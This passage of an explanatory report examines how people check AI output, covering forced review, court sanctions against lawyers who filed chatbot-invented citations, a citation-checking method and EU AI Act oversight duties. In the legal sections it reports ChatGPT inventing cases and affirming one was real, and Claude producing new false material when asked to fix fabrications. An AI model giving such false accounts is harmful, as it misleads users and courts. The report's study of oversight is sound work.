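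Making doctors read first might prevent some of this loss, because they would still practise on every case, but this is untested. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated cognitive forcing within single sessions, and calls for studies of whether it sustains expertise over time. Such a study would have to test the same staff without AI at regular intervals, because their results with AI could stay high while their own skill declined.

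### Time, and the habit of clicking through

How much work forced review adds depends on how it is done. Veterinary radiologists who read first averaged 191 seconds per X-ray, against 189 for the others. The times varied so much between individuals that a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference. Radiologists have to examine the X-ray in either order, so recording a decision first may add little work. It would add much more work for an employee who now only skims a finished AI report.

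The time a fixed delay takes is easier to calculate. Suppose a worker reviews 200 AI outputs a day, 2% of them wrong, and a 30-second wait raises the share of errors they correct by 19 points, as the forcing functions did in the meal experiment. The worker would wait 100 minutes a day and correct an average of 0.76 more errors, or more than two hours of waiting per extra error corrected. The net loss of time would be smaller if the worker used the waits to examine the cases. The calculation also leaves out any correct outputs that the worker rejects because of the delay.

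An organisation could save time by forcing review only when the AI has low confidence. This works only if low confidence is a good sign of error. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for many of its right and wrong answers. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted whether an answer was right no better than chance. Forcing review based on how serious the decision is avoids this problem, because a hospital can know that a drug is dangerous without knowing whether the AI is right about the dose.

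People can also complete a compulsory step without thinking. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, on more than 55% of questions, they had chosen to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. The published results therefore leave out many of the people who clicked through without thinking. The participants were online workers paid $2.50 for the session, so professionals would probably take more care, but employers can't exclude careless staff from their results.

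Other participants engaged more than the software required. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who had to question one assumption usually looked at several. They could earn a bonus for good feedback and worked for only an hour. The veterinary radiologists could have revealed the AI's results almost immediately, because the software had already set every finding to "no". If they had done this often and then copied the AI, they would have changed far more than 70 decisions.

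These experiments don't show what happens after months of use, when staff know which box to fill in to reach the next screen. A hospital could find out by measuring, in the first month and again in the sixth, how long doctors spend on their first answer, how often they leave the default in place, and how many planted errors they catch. If doctors gave their first answers faster but caught just as many errors, they might have become more efficient. If they also caught fewer errors, the step would have become a formality that adds delay without the intended protection.

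## Duties to check set by rule: court filings and the EU AI Act

Since 2023, courts have punished lawyers for citing cases invented by chatbots. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief can be fined or lose the case, whereas staff can click through a compulsory step at work without consequences. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists, so these filings show how a duty to check works when checking is easy. The EU AI Act sets similar duties for fields such as hiring and medicine, where errors are harder to see.

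### How invented cases reached the court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it made them up. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief in March 2023. Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows how many chances the two lawyers had to catch the error.

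Schwartz had only ChatGPT's excerpts of the decisions. He searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. The opinion doesn't establish whether he searched before filing the brief or a few weeks later, but he told nobody that he couldn't find it. He testified that he thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. LoDuca read the brief for style and opened none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

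Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply without reading it. In April the court ordered him to produce copies, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Even a quick reading of *Varghese* would have raised doubts, because the plaintiff changes from a woman suing over a death to a man denied boarding by an airline. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered yes. The lawyers admitted the truth only in late May, after the court threatened sanctions. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

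Schwartz said it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. Steven Feldman, a lawyer in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), could not claim the same ignorance, because he discussed *Mata* in his own defence. According to Judge Failla, 14 of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist. He could have checked them at a bar association library with free access to the main legal databases, but testified that he had no time to go. Instead, he had AI programs review the brief in three rounds and never checked the citations himself.

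Two days after the filing, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft. When the court demanded an explanation, Feldman's response attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear in the case. The quotation came from an article on a law firm's website. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief citing another nonexistent case, although the correct one was in earlier filings, including his own. Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client because of Feldman's conduct. In October 2026 the court also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

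Even when someone catches an AI error, the correction needs checking too. In *Brooks v. Lowe's*, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, and it produced new false material, which he filed without review.

### What courts and professional bodies require

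American lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before they used chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that a reasonable inquiry requires at least reading the cases the paper relies on.

Some judges added requirements specific to AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a human would check its text against printed reports or a traditional database. Lawyers had to file this certificate when they first appeared in a case, so it recorded only a promise to check. A 2026 amendment to one American state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires the filings themselves to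 verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to base the amount of independent verification on the tool and the task.

Other rules require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Judges can use these disclosures to decide which filings to check more closely, but a lawyer who conceals AI use avoids the extra scrutiny.

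A signed statement that work was checked is weak evidence that it was. In a New York case reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a lawyer whose briefs cited nonexistent cases told the court that she manually compares citations with the original sources. The judge found that she obviously had not done so here, since any such check would have exposed the fakes, and fined her $2,500. A court could instead require lawyers to attach the first page of each cited decision, taken from a legal database. Lawyers would find it harder to comply without looking up the case, though the attached page would not prove that anyone had read the decision.

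Penalties vary widely. The lawyer in *Brooks* paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Another federal court in Louisiana imposed the same fine, along with a one-hour course and a referral to its disciplinary committee, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reports a $20,000 sanction and a course. A California judge ordered a lawyer to pay $1,001, take a course and circulate the ruling within his firm, according to *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (Mealey's, 2026).

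A short course could have corrected Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT did not invent cases. It might have taught little to the lawyer in *Brooks*, whose clerk had just shown him the problem. After 20 hours of training, the physicians in Pakistan still made many more mistakes when given flawed advice. In *Mata*, Castel declined to order more training because the firm had already arranged some.

Small fines also give lawyers little financial reason to check. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600 in total, and skipping the check carries a 1% chance of a sanction. A $1,000 fine then adds an expected cost of $10. The total cost of getting caught would have to exceed $60,000 for checking to save money. A lost case or a damaged reputation can cost that much, so the publicity around these cases may deter lawyers more than the fines do.

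### When everyone expects someone else to check

In December 2025, an Illinois court sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and several of its lawyers, including the partner, had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI.

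The partner had used ChatGPT and knew that colleagues would review her work. The lead lawyer did the final review but did not think it included checking the cases. He told the court that only one of 58 citations was false, but the opposing lawyers found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the firm's claims. Several people reviewed the brief, but the policy did not ensure that any of them opened the cases. Similarly, pairs in Skitka's flight simulation were no better than individuals at rejecting wrong directives.

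A reviewer who receives a document just before the deadline may have no chance to check it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. A firm could avoid such late reviews by naming one person to check the citations and setting a deadline for the draft that leaves enough time.

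### Checking a citation

Four questions cover the main ways a citation can be wrong.

| Question | How to check | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a legal database and match the name, citation, court and year | Invented cases | The citation for *Varghese* belongs to a different case |
| Does it contain the quotation? | Search the full decision for the quoted words | Invented or altered quotations | Feldman's quotation from *Mata* |
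| Does it support the proposition? | Read the decision and find what the court decided | Real cases cited for something they do not establish | Nearly all the real cases in the *Mata* brief |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a tool that lists later decisions affecting the case | Decisions that a later court has overturned | A lawyer in 1993 whose only authority had been vacated on appeal |

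Checking only whether cases exist would miss many errors. MacMull's list contained at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that didn't contain the quoted words. Looking up the cases would have caught the first group, and searching for the quotations would have caught the second. A trained assistant could do both checks, since neither requires much legal skill. Deciding whether a case supports an argument takes legal judgement and more time.

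Finding a case with a similar name does not verify a citation. Feldman defended his last invented case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, with a search result for a real case with almost the same name. That case had a different citation and did not discuss the New York law at issue.

The evidence that a case is real must also come from the decision itself, because asking the chatbot, as Schwartz did, only produces more output from the same system. Specialised legal tools need checking too, even when they retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer versions may do better, but even a much lower rate would not make it safe to file a particular citation without reading the case.

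If looking up a case takes two minutes, checking a brief with 60 citations takes two hours. In Feldman's brief, this would have exposed an invented case about every nine minutes. Most briefs would yield far fewer, but a lawyer who misses one can lose the whole case.

A lawyer who can't find a case should leave it out, as Failla told Feldman. The lawyer will sometimes drop a real but obscure decision, which is a false rejection. The harm is usually small if another case supports the same point, but it can be serious if the omitted decision is the only one in the client's favour. Better database access reduces these false rejections.

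Answering the four questions doesn't reveal a relevant case that the AI left out. A brief might cite ten real cases accurately but omit the one that defeats its argument. Catching this omission error requires a search that doesn't start from the AI's list.

### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, as reported in eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026). These figures imply that the database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since.

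Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so the database misses errors that lawyers caught before filing or that nobody noticed. It probably also underrepresents real cases cited for the wrong point, since these are harder to prove than invented ones. The judge in the New York case, for example, excluded such citations when deciding which ones were fabricated.

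Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the database for Stanford in 2025 and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison). Training and disciplinary rules for lawyers do not cover them, but Rule 11 does.

A rising count cannot show that the rules are failing, because AI use and detection may be rising too. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI, 2% of them cite an invented case, and courts notice a quarter of those. The database gains 50 entries. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, 0.5% cite an invented case, and courts notice half of those. The database gains 250 entries that year, five times as many, even though a brief written with AI is now a quarter as likely to cite an invented case.

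eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, since it should also have revealed many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers mostly check the filings in front of them and have little reason to search old ones. Better detection would therefore show up mainly in new cases.

To test a certificate rule fairly, researchers would take random samples of filings from courts with and without the rule, from before and after it began, and check every citation in the same way. If the share of filings with an invented case fell more in the courts that adopted the rule, that would be reasonable evidence that the rule works. Randomly assigning new cases to require a certificate or not would give stronger evidence. Researchers should count all filings, not only those that disclose AI use, because the rule may change what lawyers disclose.

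The samples would have to be large. If 0.5% of filings contain an invented case and the rule halves that rate, each group would need about 9,400 filings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could look up most of the citations automatically and leave people to examine the ones it could not find.

Neither the database nor these court opinions provide such a comparison. The closest experiments are discouraging, because neither the order to verify in Skitka's crew experiment nor the reminder of responsibility in the hiring experiment had a significant effect. But nobody in those experiments faced a fine or an opponent looking for mistakes. Cases like Feldman's, in which a lawyer offends again after a warning, don't settle the question either, because lawyers who learned from a first sanction attract no further attention.

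### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them, to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. These organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

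The old duty was already vague, and the new one is weaker because it no longer mentions a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says that nothing already in force was rolled back, but Article 4, which contains this duty, had applied since February 2025. An employer could probably comply by offering a suitable course without testing whether staff catch more errors afterwards. Such testing matters because a course may not help. In the experiment with BCG consultants, a short overview brought no clear gain in accuracy.

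Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
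- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation may work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's crew experiment.

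Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since Skitka's crews still followed many wrong directives after learning about it. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false rejections, so what counts as effective oversight depends largely on how regulators interpret the term and how technical standards define it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and by 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Commission can also limit some of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, for certain products whose own safety laws already offer equal protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which ones.

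### Whether required oversight does more harm than good

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, criticises this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect, and that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems seem acceptable. A government agency can point to the official who reviews each decision, and the official may take the blame for errors caused by the agency's choice of software.

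For example, suppose an agency's staff make errors in 10% of cases, and an AI system would make errors in 15%. The agency adopts the system because it expects reviewers to catch half of the system's errors, which would leave an error rate of 7.5%. If reviewers catch only a fifth, and never reject a correct output, the error rate is 12%, which is higher than it was without AI.

Supporters of oversight can reply that 12% is still better than 15%, which is the right comparison if the agency would have used the system anyway. If it adopted the system only because human review was promised, the right comparison is with the 10% under its old procedure. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what organisations would do without an oversight rule, which experiments on reviewers can't show.

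Green's criticism applies less well to court filings. Feldman chose his own tools, whereas a benefits officer usually has to use whatever software the agency has bought. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to find errors and the means to do it. They or another party's lawyer exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, *Flycatcher* and the Illinois case, so an outsider could test whether anyone had met the duty to check. By contrast, a rejected job applicant rarely sees the software's rating, and a patient may never learn that a doctor followed a wrong recommendation. The legal cases are therefore a poor guide to how well Article 14 will work.

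Courts can hold institutions responsible as well as individuals. Under Rule 11, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, and the Illinois firm paid five times as much as the partner who used ChatGPT. This gives firms a reason to provide database access and time for checking, which individual staff often can't secure for themselves.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt it. He does not propose simply removing the human reviewer. Regulators could apply Article 14 in a similar way if they treat effective oversight as a claim that needs testing. For example, a company selling hiring software could have recruiters review a realistic mix of right and wrong ratings, then report how many of each the recruiters rejected. Providers of Annex III systems have until December 2027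 to run such tests, although the wording of Article 14 does not clearly oblige them to.
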